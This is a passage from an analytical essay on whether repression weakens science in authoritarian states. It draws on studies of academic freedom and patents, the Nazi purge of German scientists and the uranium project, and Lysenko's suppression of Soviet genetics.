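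That gain is small. Apart from these indirect effects, democracy was associated with fewer patents, and the indirect benefits offset only about 16% of the loss. Taken at face value, the overall estimate implies that the same change of regime would cut patents by more than a quarter, although the margin of error includes no effect. Eleven years is also a short time to see the effects of a political transition. Still, a country that holds elections but keeps censorship is unlikely to see many more inventions, and a dictatorship might gain something by loosening censorship.

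### Papers and citations

Studies of research papers test the first premise more directly than patent studies do. In *Is research performance related to academic freedom?*, Lott and Bornmann (2026) asked whether China, which has little academic freedom but rapid growth in publications, is an exception. They measured differences between countries separately from changes within each country over time.

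| Comparison | Estimated effect | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Between countries | 1.80 | 1.46 to 2.13 |
| Within a country over time | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.06 |

Freer countries perform much better, but countries that become freer barely improve, and the small improvement could be chance. Lasting differences between countries, such as wealth, might account for most of the gap. Freedom might also improve science slowly, since a university that spent forty years under censorship needs new professors and new habits. If so, a study of annual changes would miss most of the benefit. Lott and Bornmann's result is evidence against the idea that a crackdown weakens a country's science within a few years, but we can learn less from it about the effects over a generation.

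Other studies do find an effect within countries. *Democracy, Complexity, and Science* (Whetsell, Dimand and colleagues, 2021) followed 124 countries from 2007 to 2017 and found that when a country became more democratic, its field-weighted citation impact rose. This measure compares a country's citations with the world average for the same fields and years, so a score of 1 is average. The effect is modest. Going from the lowest level of democracy in the sample to the highest would add only about 0.16 to a country's score. Democracy also changes little in most countries over eleven years, so a few unusual countries may have produced much of the result.

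International collaboration reduced the gap. Less democratic countries gained more citations from writing papers with foreigners than democratic countries did, although Whetsell and colleagues had expected democracies to benefit most. The result fits the First World War evidence, in which fields that relied on foreign research lost most from isolation. But in a later study of 170 countries, Whetsell found that democracies form more and stronger research ties with other countries, and that countries tend to collaborate with others whose governments resemble their own.

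### Which fields suffer

The averages also hide differences between subjects. *How Does Democratization Affect the Production of Knowledge?* (Tayebi, 2021) compared citations per paper in five fields across more than 120 countries from 1996 to 2017. After a country became democratic, its social science papers received about 16% more citations than they otherwise would have. Business research gained by a similar amount, but that estimate was less certain. Tayebi found no clear effect on citations in engineering, medicine or agriculture, or on patents.

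Tayebi then used democracy in other countries of the same region as an instrument for a country's own democracy. Democracy often spreads in regional waves, as it did through Latin America in the 1970s and 1980s, and a neighbour's revolution should not directly change how often people cite a country's papers. This method raised the estimated gain in social science to 190% or more, which is implausibly large. Engineering also seemed to benefit, but that effect disappeared when Tayebi controlled for the share of people with higher education. Tayebi also found that regional waves predicted democracy less reliably than earlier work had suggested. The simpler 16% estimate is more believable, although it rests on only 38 transitions to democracy and 29 reversals.

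If this pattern is right, the first premise holds mainly for subjects that could embarrass the government. But in *Science at risk?*, Fernandez, Chykina and Lin (2024) studied 17 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 1981 to 2007. They found that more academic freedom went with more papers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and with papers in better journals. The sample did not include China or the Soviet Union, so the result mainly concerns differences among fairly free countries. It does count against the idea that academic freedom makes no difference to engineers and physicists.

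*Dictators, Democracies, and Discoveries* compiles data on universities, scientists and major discoveries around the world since 1900. Countries with better political institutions have larger academic sectors and produce more research, including the kind that wins Nobel Prizes. They also produce more frontier research per researcher, so size alone does not explain their lead.

The project also carried out event studies, which line up countries by the year their institutions sharply improved or declined and compare research before and after. If research was already rising before the change, the change probably did not cause the rise. The project concludes from these tests that changes in institutions drive the differences in research. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between Switzerland and Chad, but wars, economic crises and emigration often come in the same year as a new regime,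 and lining up the dates does not separate their effects from the regime's. The project's abstract gives no effect sizes.

Its most useful finding for the argument is that autocracies concentrate their research on a narrower set of fields than democracies do. They excel in some of these fields but lack the broad exploration found in democracies. This supports the weak version's claim about fewer fields, but it counts against the strong version, since excellence in a few fields may be all that a particular technology needs. How harmful this narrowness is depends on whether the government picks the right fields. Polanyi's objection to choosing research by its likely uses applies here, except where the government already knows what it wants to build.

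Sudden political change can affect research even when one authoritarian government replaces another, as happened in Iran's 1979 revolution. *The 1979 Iranian Revolution and the Lost Decade of Science* (2025) estimates how Iranian science would have developed without the revolution and finds a lost decade. Output grew very quickly from the early 2000s, but quality recovered more slowly. Iran's field-weighted citation impact rose from far below the world average of 1.0 to roughly that level by 2020, while the Netherlands and Singapore stayed above 1.5. The long war with Iraq in the 1980s and the loss of access to much foreign equipment and data also held Iranian science back. Even so, Iran reached average quality within a few decades with very little academic freedom.

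### Freedom, courts and productivity

Good science makes a country richer only if somebody uses it. Berggren and Bjørnskov tested whether academic freedom raises productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from its workers and capital. Using five-year averages for up to 127 countries between 1960 and 2015, they found no effect on average.

Berggren and Bjørnskov did find an effect in countries with good courts, which they measured by how effectively a country disciplines and removes corrupt or politically motivated judges. Among the roughly one-quarter of observations that scored above 0.7 out of 1, more academic freedom was associated with faster productivity growth. They suggest that universities produce ideas and entrepreneurs turn them into products, but only if they expect to keep the profits. An autocracy with unreliable courts might therefore give its academics more freedom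 and gain little economically.

The timing does not fit this explanation well. The effect appeared within the same five years, weakened when Berggren and Bjørnskov used academic freedom from five years earlier, and vanished at ten years. New knowledge usually takes longer to reach factories. Their instruments, successful coups and property rights written into law, predict academic freedom only moderately well, and Berggren and Bjørnskov do not make strong causal claims. The growth figures are also doubtful, since autocracies often exaggerate them.

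### What the 41% estimate implies for China

To apply the estimate to a particular country, the change in its index score first has to be expressed in standard deviations:

predicted patents / patents without the change = exp(0.345 × change in score / 0.32)

The 41% comes from a coefficient of 0.345, since exp(0.345) is 1.41. For the 25 countries that patent most, which include China, the coefficient is 0.765. China's score fell by 0.12 between 2011 and 2021 and ended below 0.25, while countries in Europe and North America averaged above 0.75.

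| Change in academic freedom | All countries | Top 25 patenting countries |
|---|---|---|
| Fall of 0.12, as in China from 2011 to 2021 | 12% fewer patents | 25% fewer patents |
| Rise from 0.25 to 0.75 | 71% more patents | 230% more patents |

According to the World Intellectual Property Organization, China's patent office received about 526,000 applications for invention patents in 2011 and about 1.59 million in 2021. Academic freedom in China fell over the same period.

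This is consistent with the estimate, which predicts that China would file 12% fewer patents than it would have with its freedom unchanged. If that is right, Chinese applications would have grown about 3.4-fold without that loss, instead of threefold. Applications grew because China had more money for research and many more engineers, and because officials paid firms to file. Those subsidies also mean that the tripling exaggerates how much more China invented. Still, the estimated harm can be small compared with the other influences on patenting in a fast-growing country. Over those ten years, China's patents grew by more than the 71% that the main estimate predicts from a jump to Western levels of academic freedom.

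Each country counts once a year in these studies, so Fiji has as much influence on the result as China. The average can correctly describe what usually happens when a country becomes less free, even if one large country is an exception, but it is a poor way to predict where most of the world's research will come from.

China could depart from the average for either of two reasons. Its spending and size may outweigh the harm, in which case a freer China would do even better and the first premise still holds. Or the harm may be smaller in China, perhaps because the Party mostly leaves engineers alone, in which case the premise fails for the country that matters most. The larger estimate for the top 25 patenting countries fits the first explanation, and Tayebi's results by field fit the second, but country panels cannot show which is right.

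Better evidence may come from the present decline in academic freedom. Chemistry World's *Academic freedom slides globally, as it takes a nosedive in the US* reports that the index recorded declines in 50 countries over the last decade and improvements in nine, but the effects on research may take many years to appear. Audretsch and colleagues suggest looking at countries whose politics changed abruptly in the past, such as Germany, the Soviet Union and Korea.

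## Nazi Germany as the exception

People treat Nazi Germany as an exception mainly because of its weapons. The V-2 was the world's first long-range ballistic missile, and no other country had a comparable rocket. On its first successful flight, on 3 October 1942, it rose 60 miles and traveled 118 miles in about five minutes (Astronomy, *Oct. 3, 1942*). Germany fired more than 3,000 V-2s in combat from September 1944 (Smithsonian Magazine, *Wernher von Braun's V-2 Rocket*).

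German researchers were also first, or among the first, in other fields:

- In August 1939, the Heinkel He 178 made the first flight by a jet aircraft. The Messerschmitt Me 262, a jet fighter, entered combat in 1944.
- Chemical companies turned coal into liquid fuel on a scale that no other country attempted. By early 1944 their plants supplied most of the air force's fuel.
- In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, in Berlin.
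- In 1939 Franz Hermann Müller, a doctor in Cologne, compared lung cancer patients with healthy people and found far more heavy smokers among the patients. Two researchers in Jena reached the same result in 1943. The British and American studies that persuaded most doctors came out in 1950.

A totalitarian state built the rocket first, which refutes the strong version of the argument for at least one technology. This does not show that repression left German science unharmed, because Germany started from such a high level that it could lose a great deal and still have more talent than most countries. Between 1910 and 1940, scientists at German universities won 27% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and 42% of those in chemistry, according to the economist Fabian Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* (2008).

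### The 1933 dismissals

On 7 April 1933, about two months after Hitler took power, his government passed the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service. Most German professors were civil servants, so the law covered them, and further orders extended it to other university staff. It removed anyone with a Jewish parent or grandparent, including baptised Christians, and anyone whose past politics put their loyalty in doubt. People who had held their posts since 1914, had fought at the front or had lost a father or son in the First World War could stay at first, but the government ended that exemption in 1935, by which time many of those it protected had already left.

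*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) reports that an early count found 1,111 dismissals in 1933 and 1934 among 7,266 university researchers, or about 15%. Jews made up about 0.7% of the German population.

The dismissed scientists were much more influential than one would expect from their numbers. The table gives Waldinger's figures as quoted in a Progress Forum essay on his research, *Bombs, Brains, and Science*. The last column is calculated from the others.

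| Field | Share of scientists dismissed | Their share of top-journal papers before 1933 | Their share of citations to pre-1933 papers | Citations per scientist, relative to those who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 15.0% | 23.8% | 64% | about 10 times |
| Mathematics | 18.7% | 31.0% | 61.3% | about 7 times |
| Chemistry | 14.1% | 22.0% | 23.4% | about 2 times |

In physics, the dismissed scientists published less than twice as many papers per head as their colleagues but received ten times as many citations. A few people, such as Albert Einstein and Max Born, probably account for much of that difference, and the typical dismissed physicist was not ten times better than the typical one who stayed. Still, Germany lost most of its best-known physics in about two years. Chemistry lost far less of its most influential work, which may help explain why German chemical technology remained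 strong.

### Damage to departments

In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared the loss of scientists with the loss of buildings. Departments lost anywhere from none to more than half of their staff in the purge, and Allied bombs later destroyed some university buildings and missed others. Neither kind of loss was closely related to a department's prospects. The number of committed Nazis in a department did not predict how many colleagues it lost. British bombing was so inaccurate that only about a fifth of crews got within five miles of their target, and a raid on Karlsruhe and Stuttgart in October 1941 also hit 25 other cities.

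Dismissing 10% of a department's scientists cut its output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction lasted until at least 1980, when the data end. Bombing that destroyed 10% of a department's buildings cut output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and that effect faded. By 1970 the bombed departments were doing slightly better than others, perhaps because they had rebuilt with modern equipment. If the effect of dismissals is proportional, the output of a department that lost half its scientists, as Göttingen's mathematics department did, would have fallen by one standard deviation.

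Waldinger also estimated that between 1933 and 1980, departments with dismissals published 9,576 fewer papers in top journals than they otherwise would have, a reduction of 33.5%. The dismissed scientists published only 1,181 such papers over the same period, so their own papers can't account for most of the loss. He estimated that bombing reduced the output of the affected departments by 1,028 papers, or 5.7%.

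Hiring seems to explain most of the remaining loss. In Clarivate's *Web of Science Backfiles Illuminate a Dark Past*, Waldinger says that once a department loses its stars, the quality of its new recruits collapses and stays low. He suggests that such departments may no longer recognise good candidates, or good candidates may no longer want to join them. If candidates stayed away because of how a university had treated its staff, a purge would do more lasting harm than the same number of deaths or retirements. Losing a scientist in the top 5% did several times as much damage as losing an average one.

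The loss to German science as a whole is less certain than the loss to particular departments, because Waldinger's method compares departments with each other. If a promising physicist chose Munich because Göttingen had declined, Germany still had the physicist, and the national loss was smaller than the estimate implies. The method also can't detect harm that fell on every department equally, such as isolation from foreign colleagues, which would make the national loss larger.

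### Colleagues and students

Waldinger's 2008 study followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all 33 German universities and technical universities from 1925 to 1938. Among scientists who kept their jobs, those whose departments lost many people, or very good people, were no less productive than those whose departments lost nobody. The same was true when he counted only the loss of colleagues in the same specialism, such as theoretical physics.

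Co-authors were the exception. A physicist who lost a co-author of average quality became 12.5% less productive, and a chemist 16.5% less. The effect came entirely from pairs who had published together within the previous four years. Scientists who lost a very good co-author also published fewer papers that did not involve that person, so they had lost advice and ideas as well as help with joint papers.

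Doctoral students suffered more. *Quality Matters* covers everyone who took a doctorate in mathematics at a German university between 1923 and 1938, and compares students in departments that lost professors with students elsewhere. When the quality of a department's professors, measured by their citations, fell by one standard deviation:

- the chance that a student published the dissertation in a top journal fell by 13 percentage points
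- the chance of becoming a full professor fell by 10 points
- the chance that anyone ever cited the student's work fell by 16 points
- lifetime citations fell by 6.3, when the average student received about 11.

Established professors had contacts across the country and abroad, but students depended on the faculty in their own department. As a result, a purged university's output can look healthy for some years.

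The results for students come only from mathematics. A chemistry student in a well-equipped laboratory might have depended less on a famous professor, but Waldinger found long-run losses in all three sciences, so other fields are unlikely to have escaped harm.

### Gains to the United States

About 2,400 German Jewish academics had fled by 1944, according to Joint Data Center's *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*. In *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) measured what the chemists among them contributed to American technology. They chose chemistry because inventors usually patent chemical discoveries, while governments often kept physics research secret, according to *Jews who fled Nazis revolutionized US science, Stanford economist says* (2014).

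In *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (NBER, 2014), Moser and colleagues compared American patents in the émigrés' research fields with American patents in the fields of other German chemists. After 1933, patenting by US inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields. Because the émigrés might have moved into fields that were already growing in America, Moser and colleagues also looked at the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when they could not have known where they would end up, and again found a substantial increase. Much of the gain came from American researchers who entered these fields because the émigrés were there. Patenting stayed higher into the 1950s.

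A purge can therefore put a country further behind its rivals than its own losses alone would. In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, wrote the memorandum that first showed a workable way to make an atomic bomb. Hans Bethe, whom the University of Tübingen dismissed in 1933, later led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory.

### Aryan physics

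The regime also had a chance to impose a doctrine on physics. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had won Nobel Prizes in 1905 and 1919, led a small movement for "Aryan physics" (*Deutsche Physik*). They claimed that race determines how people do science, and that Aryans observed nature as it is, through experiments, while Jews produced abstract theories and publicised themselves. The movement mainly attacked relativity and the more mathematical parts of quantum theory.

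*How 2 Pro-Nazi Nobelists Attacked Einstein's "Jewish Science"*, by the science writer Philip Ball (2014), traces the doctrine largely to resentment. Lenard and Stark were experimentalists who struggled with the new mathematics and thought Einstein had taken credit for their ideas. Stark had also repeatedly failed to get the professorships he wanted, and he blamed this on a "Jewish and pro-Semitic circle" around physicists who were mostly not Jewish.

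Lenard and Stark had supported Hitler in print since 1924, and he rewarded them. Stark became president of both the national institute for physical measurement and the main agency for research grants, and also tried to take control of the physics journals. By 1936 he had lost the grants agency, and in 1939 he had to retire from the institute. According to Walker's *The German Physical Society under National Socialism in Context*, Stark failed mainly because he had made as many enemies as friends among leading Nazis. Many offices below Hitler competed for power, and when Stark found a patron in one, other physicists found more useful patrons in others.

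Walker, a historian of German physics, also argues that the Nazi leadership never planned to transform science, because most leading Nazis did not consider it important enough. In the regime's first years, calls for an "Aryan science" helped the party bring universities into line. Once Germany was rearming, powerful people cared more about what physicists could do for them than about whether their theories were ideologically pure.

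Aryan physics did some harm. Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics, was the obvious choice for Arnold Sommerfeld's chair in Munich, but Stark's allies attacked him as a "white Jew" and the post went to Wilhelm Müller, an undistinguished engineer. Physics World's *Science in a dictatorship* blames such decisions for the collapse of German physics' reputation. However, Walker found that most journals stayed remarkably free of political influence. They kept publishing work on relativity, and German physicists still cited Einstein and other émigrés. The dismissals probably did far more damage to physics than the doctrine did.

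This only partly fits the idea that rulers protect the fields they need, because the same regime had just thrown out scientists who accounted for most of the citations in German physics. Its interest in useful science did more to protect theories such as relativity than to protect Jewish physicists.

### The uranium project

German scientists discovered fission, and the army had a research project on it by September 1939, but Germany never came close to building an atomic bomb. If repression was the reason, this failure would be strong evidence that repressing science keeps a country from frontier technology. Historians and physicists have proposed at least three other explanations.

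German scientists explained Germany's lack of an atomic bomb by saying they had not wanted to build one. After the war, the British held ten of them at Farm Hall, a country house with hidden microphones. When they heard about Hiroshima, they first refused to believe it. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker then argued that Germany had no bomb because "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* recounts that Otto Hahn immediately said he did not believe that, and that Erich Bagge privately called it absurd.

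*Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) defends a milder account, in which Heisenberg was relieved when the government dropped the idea of a bomb in 1942 because he no longer had to choose between building one and risking his life. He may have felt that relief, but it does not explain who made the decision or why. The claim that the scientists refused on principle is weaker still, because they put it together only after they knew that the Americans had built a bomb.

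Scientific mistakes are another possible cause, but the usual example may not have been a mistake. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows its neutrons. The Americans used graphite, a form of carbon, while the Germans chose heavy water, which was very scarce. That choice is usually blamed on an error by Walther Bothe, whose measurements in January 1941 suggested that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) re-examined the American and German material and found that Bothe was right about the graphite Germany had, which was too impure to use.

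The other alleged mistake concerns critical mass, the smallest amount of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) quotes Peierls, who wrote that the Germans never estimated it carefully and so tended to greatly overestimate how big a bomb would have to be. At Farm Hall, Heisenberg's first explanation of the American bomb was completely wrong, but about a week later he gave his colleagues a much better one. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* reports that Bethe concluded Heisenberg could have worked out the critical mass during the war if he had tried, and was therefore not working on a bomb. Walker agrees that the second calculation was better but says it still missed the right figure.

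Neither account explains why nobody in Germany corrected Heisenberg for six years. It may have been because the bomb was not his task. But the purge had also removed several of the people best able to check his reasoning. Two of them, Frisch and Peierls, did the calculation in Britain within a few days.

The third explanation is money and priorities, and the evidence for it is stronger. In December 1941, with the German army in trouble outside Moscow, the head of army research told institute directors that he could justify the project only if it was certain to produce something useful in the foreseeable future. *Piles of piles* (2020) describes how the army then cut its funding and handed the project to a civilian council. The Americans made the opposite choice at about the same time. They expected a long war that a bomb might decide, while the Germans thought nobody could finish a bomb before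 the war ended.

Germany's wartime nuclear programme was far smaller than its V-2 programme or the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, put its cost at about 10 million marks. The V-2 cost 2 billion marks and the Manhattan Project 2 billion dollars. The electricity for a single American enrichment plant cost about as much as the entire German nuclear programme.

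Popp and colleagues argue that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb, because separating the rare explosive form of uranium took about two-thirds of the Manhattan Project's money and workers. A bomb made from plutonium, which forms inside a reactor, was less clearly impossible. The American plutonium works cost roughly half as much as the V-2 programme. Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs in 1944, but only if it had begun a determined effort by mid-1940, and even then the chances were poor. They conclude that the bomb programme "was never started". Albert Speer, the armaments minister, committed the money to the V-2 after deciding in June 1942 that a bomb was hopeless.

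Walker thinks the German scientists did as much as they could with the materials and money they had, but Popp and colleagues think the scientists never understood how a bomb would work and that nobody asked them to find out. In *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of Walker's book, Reed (2025) adds that by 1942 the British and Americans were already far ahead on questions such as critical mass and how to set off the explosion. Reed also lists poor coordination, feuds between research groups and Allied attacks among the reasons for the failure.

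The uranium project is weaker evidence for the argument about repression than it looks, because a democratic Germany with the same economy, in the same war, would probably not have had a bomb by 1945 either. Repression may still have contributed to the decision not to try. Heisenberg said at Farm Hall that he and his colleagues would not have had the "moral courage" in 1942 to ask the government for 120,000 workers. Scientists who fear the consequences of failure have good reason to promise little, although an honest physicist in any country might have hesitated to make that request during a war.

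### From victims to collaborators

The story of reluctant physicists was part of a broader account that scientists gave after 1945, in which real scientists had stayed out of politics while a few Nazi fanatics abused their work. Many early histories relied on the scientists' memoirs and repeated this account.

From 1980 onwards, the German historian Herbert Mehrtens did more than anyone else to replace this picture. *Collaborative relations and irresponsible purity* (Walker, 2024) describes how he shifted attention from Aryan physics and famous theorists to the ordinary links between laboratories, industry and the army. Mehrtens accepted that the expulsions and official incompetence had damaged part of German science, but he found that in many areas the regime used the remaining scientists intensively and gave them more to do. From 1936, as rearmament accelerated, scientists could present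 their research as service to the German people and gain more independence in return.

Mehrtens called this relationship collaboration. Theoretical physicists, whose work had no obvious use, offered the government a major new source of energy. Fritz Haber resigned as head of his chemistry institute in Berlin in 1933 after he was ordered to dismiss most of his staff. The army put in a temporary replacement, and the next permanent director devoted much of the institute to chemical weapons. Later historians found similar cooperation in aeronautics, rocketry and metals research. Some scientists also took part in experiments on concentration camp prisoners.

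This history complicates one part of Merton's theory, his view that the ideal of pure science helped to protect research from outside control. Mehrtens argued that under the Nazis, defending pure science led to collaboration, because scientists kept their independence by winning the support of the army or the chemical company IG Farben. The ideal protected their freedom to choose methods and theories, but it did not stop them from serving the regime, and it gave them a reason not to ask what their work was for.

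Many German scientists cooperated willingly with the Nazi regime, so forcing secret opponents to work does not fully explain technical successes such as the V-2. A dictatorship can apparently get good work from free-minded professionals by offering money, status and some independence, provided they belong to a group it does not persecute.

### Three readings of the German record

Repression harmed German science, even though Germany built the V-2. Waldinger found that departments that lost scientists did worse for nearly half a century than departments that did not, and that students in the departments with losses had poorer careers.

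A better explanation is that the regime relied on science it had inherited. Most of the achievements usually credited to Nazi Germany began before 1933.

| Achievement | Before 1933 | After 1933 |
|---|---|---|
| V-2 rocket | The army was already paying for research on liquid-fuel rockets in 1932 | A much larger engine, guidance and supersonic flight |
| Jet aircraft | Göttingen had led research on the flow of air since 1904 | The first flight, two years before Britain's |
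| Synthetic fuel | German chemists had developed the two main processes by 1925 | Production on a very large scale |
| Nuclear fission | Hahn and the physicist Lise Meitner had worked together since 1907 | The discovery itself |
| Tobacco and cancer | The doctor Fritz Lickint had published statistics linking the two in 1929 | Comparisons of patients with healthy people |

Fission, the most important discovery made in Germany under Nazi rule, is the clearest case. Meitner, who came from a Jewish family in Vienna, led the uranium research with Hahn until the regime forced her to flee in July 1938, five months before the discovery. She and her nephew Frisch then worked out in Sweden what Hahn and Strassmann had found.

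Inheritance explains fission and synthetic fuel well, but the rocket less well. In 1932 German engineers had only small experimental rockets, and most of the work that turned them into a weapon took place under Hitler. The third reading, that the regime was good at mobilising engineers but poor at renewing its science, is a more convincing explanation of the rocket.

The V-2 suited that kind of state. Popp and colleagues describe its development as the step-by-step improvement of a known technology. For example, when the rockets kept exploding as they fell back through the atmosphere, engineers packed glass wool around the warhead, and about 70% of the rockets then reached the ground intact. Engineers could quickly tell from each test whether a change had worked. Factories eventually produced more than 600 rockets a month.

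They did so with slave labour. Popp and colleagues count some 60,000 concentration camp prisoners and forced labourers who worked on the rocket, a third of whom died. *Astronomy* puts the deaths at about 10,000. On either count, more people died producing the V-2 than were killed by it, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Wonder Weapons and Slave Labor* (2020) also notes. The rockets killed about 5,500 people, fewer than two for each one launched, and did not change the course of the war. The regime could concentrate money, engineers and prisoners on a technical goal, but the weapon it chose was very expensive and inaccurate, and carried a small warhead.

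The second and third readings are compatible. The regime inherited excellent scientists and engineers, expelled many of the best scientists, and put most of the rest to work on weapons. This supports the first premise, that authoritarian states produce weaker science, because repression clearly damaged German science. It also weakens the second premise, that weaker science keeps these states from frontier technology, at least over a short period, because a government can build that technology with people trained under a freer system. A regime that took over a country with advanced AI could benefit in the same way.

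### What twelve years can show

The Nazis weren't in power long enough to show whether they could have kept this up. Nearly all their senior scientists had trained under earlier governments. Wernher von Braun, the V-2's technical chief, began his studies in 1930. Germany was also at war for six of the twelve years, which took young men out of the universities and made much research secret. For this reason, Waldinger's studies of colleagues and students cover only the years up to 1938.

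Nazi Germany quickly purged leading scientists, and its weapons programmes still advanced afterwards. The regime lasted only twelve years, too short a time to show how well it would have replaced those scientists. The decline in the training of mathematicians suggests it would have struggled. But the government had already dropped Aryan physics when it got in the way, and might have spent more on universities if it had noticed that it was running out of good physicists.

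The departments that the Nazis purged were still behind in 1980, even though West Germany and Austria had elected governments and free universities for most of the period that Waldinger studied. Such lasting damage may be one reason the country panels find large differences between free and unfree countries but little improvement when a country becomes freer. If a study had compared German science in 1940 and 1950, for example, some of the damage from the dictatorship would have looked like an effect of democracy.

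## Science in the Soviet Union

Unlike Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union lasted long enough, almost seventy years, to show whether a totalitarian state can keep producing good scientists. By the end it had the largest scientific workforce in the world, nearly all of it educated under Communist rule. Its mathematicians and theoretical physicists were among the best anywhere, although Stalin's police had imprisoned or shot some of their teachers. The country had been among the leaders in genetics in the 1920s, but suppressed the subject from 1948 to 1964. Since one government ruled all these fields, comparing them can help explain why repression ruined some and not others.

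### Lysenko and genetics

In the 1920s, foreign geneticists came to work in the Soviet Union, and the government supported genetics because it expected the research to help farming. The leading Soviet geneticist, Nikolai Vavilov, collected seeds in about 50 countries and became president of the new Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences in 1929. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) describes how Soviet genetics later collapsed.

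Stalin forced peasants into collective farms from the late 1920s, and about six million people died in the famine of 1932–33. Officials wanted quick remedies for the farming crisis. Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, offered one called vernalisation, which meant chilling the seeds of winter wheat so that farmers could sow them in spring. Botanists had known since the nineteenth century that cold changes when such plants ripen, but nobody had shown that the treatment raised yields. Lysenko also believed that the plants passed the change on to their offspring, which geneticists already knew to be false. He and his ally Isai Prezent later denied that genes exist.

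Plant scientists advised thorough trials of vernalisation, but in 1931 the government ordered farms to start using it at once. Geneticists said they needed four or five years to breed a new variety, while Lysenko promised to do it in two or three. By 1935 vernalisation had proved very laborious, and it sometimes did harm because fewer of the treated seeds germinated. Lysenko blamed enemies for these problems, an explanation that appealed to Stalin.

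Between 1936 and 1938 the authorities shot 12 of the agricultural academy's 52 full members. Lysenko became its president in 1938. The next year he and Prezent complained to the head of the government about Vavilov's "anti-Soviet" remarks. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in early 1943. At least ten other leading researchers from his plant institute were shot or died in prison, and 12 more spent years in prison or exile. For comparison, Borinskaya and colleagues cite a count of two biologists killed by the regime in all of Nazi Germany.

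Even then, universities taught genetics and biologists criticised Lysenko openly. In April 1948, Yuri Zhdanov, who ran the science section of the Communist Party's Central Committee, attacked him. Lysenko complained to Stalin, and Zhdanov had to write a letter of repentance, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko*. Stalin had personally given Lysenko seeds of a branching wheat, which Lysenko promised would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, compared with 700 to 800 for ordinary wheat.

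Stalin then reviewed Lysenko's speech for a special session of the academy, which opened on 31 July 1948. Eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. According to the transcript, *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science* (1948), Lysenko announced in his closing remarks that the Central Committee "has examined my report and approved it", and the audience rose to applaud. From then on, anyone who defended genetics was contradicting the party. Three of the eight recanted immediately, and only Joseph Rapoport never did. The party expelled him, and he could not return to science for about ten years.

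That autumn, universities dismissed 127 teachers, 66 of them professors. Several thousand people eventually lost their jobs, rank or leading positions. Officials had textbooks and laboratory strains destroyed. The campaign also spread to other parts of biology, and in 1950 speakers at official meetings praised a researcher who claimed to have watched cells form out of unstructured matter.

Some geneticists hid their methods. Pavel Lukyanenko, who had used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding, rust-resistant wheat, told the 1948 session that he had followed Lysenko's approach. This allowed useful breeding to continue, but Lysenko's theory got credit for harvests it had nothing to do with, which made it harder for officials to discover that the theory was wrong.

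Soviet genetics recovered slowly. In 1955, two years after Stalin's death, more than 300 scientists signed a letter demanding an end to Lysenko's dominance. Physics institutes began to house genetics laboratories in 1956 and 1957, and the first new genetics textbook came out in 1963. But Lysenko had also won over the next Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and genetics returned fully to teaching and research only after the party removed Khrushchev in October 1964. By then biologists elsewhere had discovered the structure of DNA and deciphered much of the genetic code. Lysenko's followers still held many posts, and the official who had chaired the 1948 session ran the agricultural academy until 1978.

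Lysenko attacked his opponents in ideological language, but ideology may not be the main reason he won. Holloway (2019), in *Science, Technology, and Modernity*, gives more weight to the state of the farms. The geneticists' hybrid varieties required fresh seed to be distributed every year, which was hardly possible in the chaotic countryside. Lysenko's methods didn't require this, and officials could adopt them without admitting that collectivisation had failed. If Holloway is right, a field is in danger whenever its findings might expose a failed policy, even if the official philosophy has little bearing on it.

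The Lysenko affair also counts against the idea that rulers protect the sciences they need. The Soviet state needed food at least as badly as weapons, but officials monitored the results of Lysenko's methods very poorly, and he could always promise a better harvest next time.

### How physics escaped

Soviet police arrested more than 100 physicists in Leningrad alone in 1937 and 1938, according to *How the politicisation of science allowed rogue theories to prosper* (Kumar, 2016). One was Matvei Bronstein, an early theorist of quantum gravity, whom the police shot at the age of 31.

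In April 1938 the police in Moscow arrested Lev Landau, perhaps the country's best theoretical physicist, who had helped write a leaflet comparing Stalin with Hitler. Landau survived because Pyotr Kapitsa, the powerful director of his institute, needed him. Kapitsa had recently discovered that very cold liquid helium flows without friction, and he told the government that he needed Landau to explain it. The police released Landau after a year in prison, once Kapitsa had vouched for his behaviour. Landau published the explanation in 1941 and won the Nobel Prize for this work in 1962.

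After the Americans bombed Hiroshima, the whole scientific profession became useful to the Soviet state. In January 1946 Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, that the state could surely let several thousand people live very well, with country houses and cars. Kojevnikov (1999), in *Dialogues about knowledge and power in totalitarian political culture*, sees this as an offer of privileges instead of political power, which the party would not share.

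Physics still came close to a session of its own. A few months after Lysenko's victory, officials began to prepare a conference on the teaching of physics, with a draft resolution that called for a struggle against "kowtowing and groveling before the West". They cancelled the conference days before it was due to start. Borinskaya and colleagues state that only the military importance of nuclear research saved quantum physics and relativity from condemnation. Holloway finds this plausible, but notes that no document confirms it and that the organisers were also quarrelling bitterly with each other. There is firmer evidence from 1952, when leading nuclear scientists complained to Lavrentii Beria, who was in charge of the bomb project, that an article attacking quantum mechanics would harm the teaching of physics and so the project. Stalin never ruled on a theory in physics as he had on genetics.

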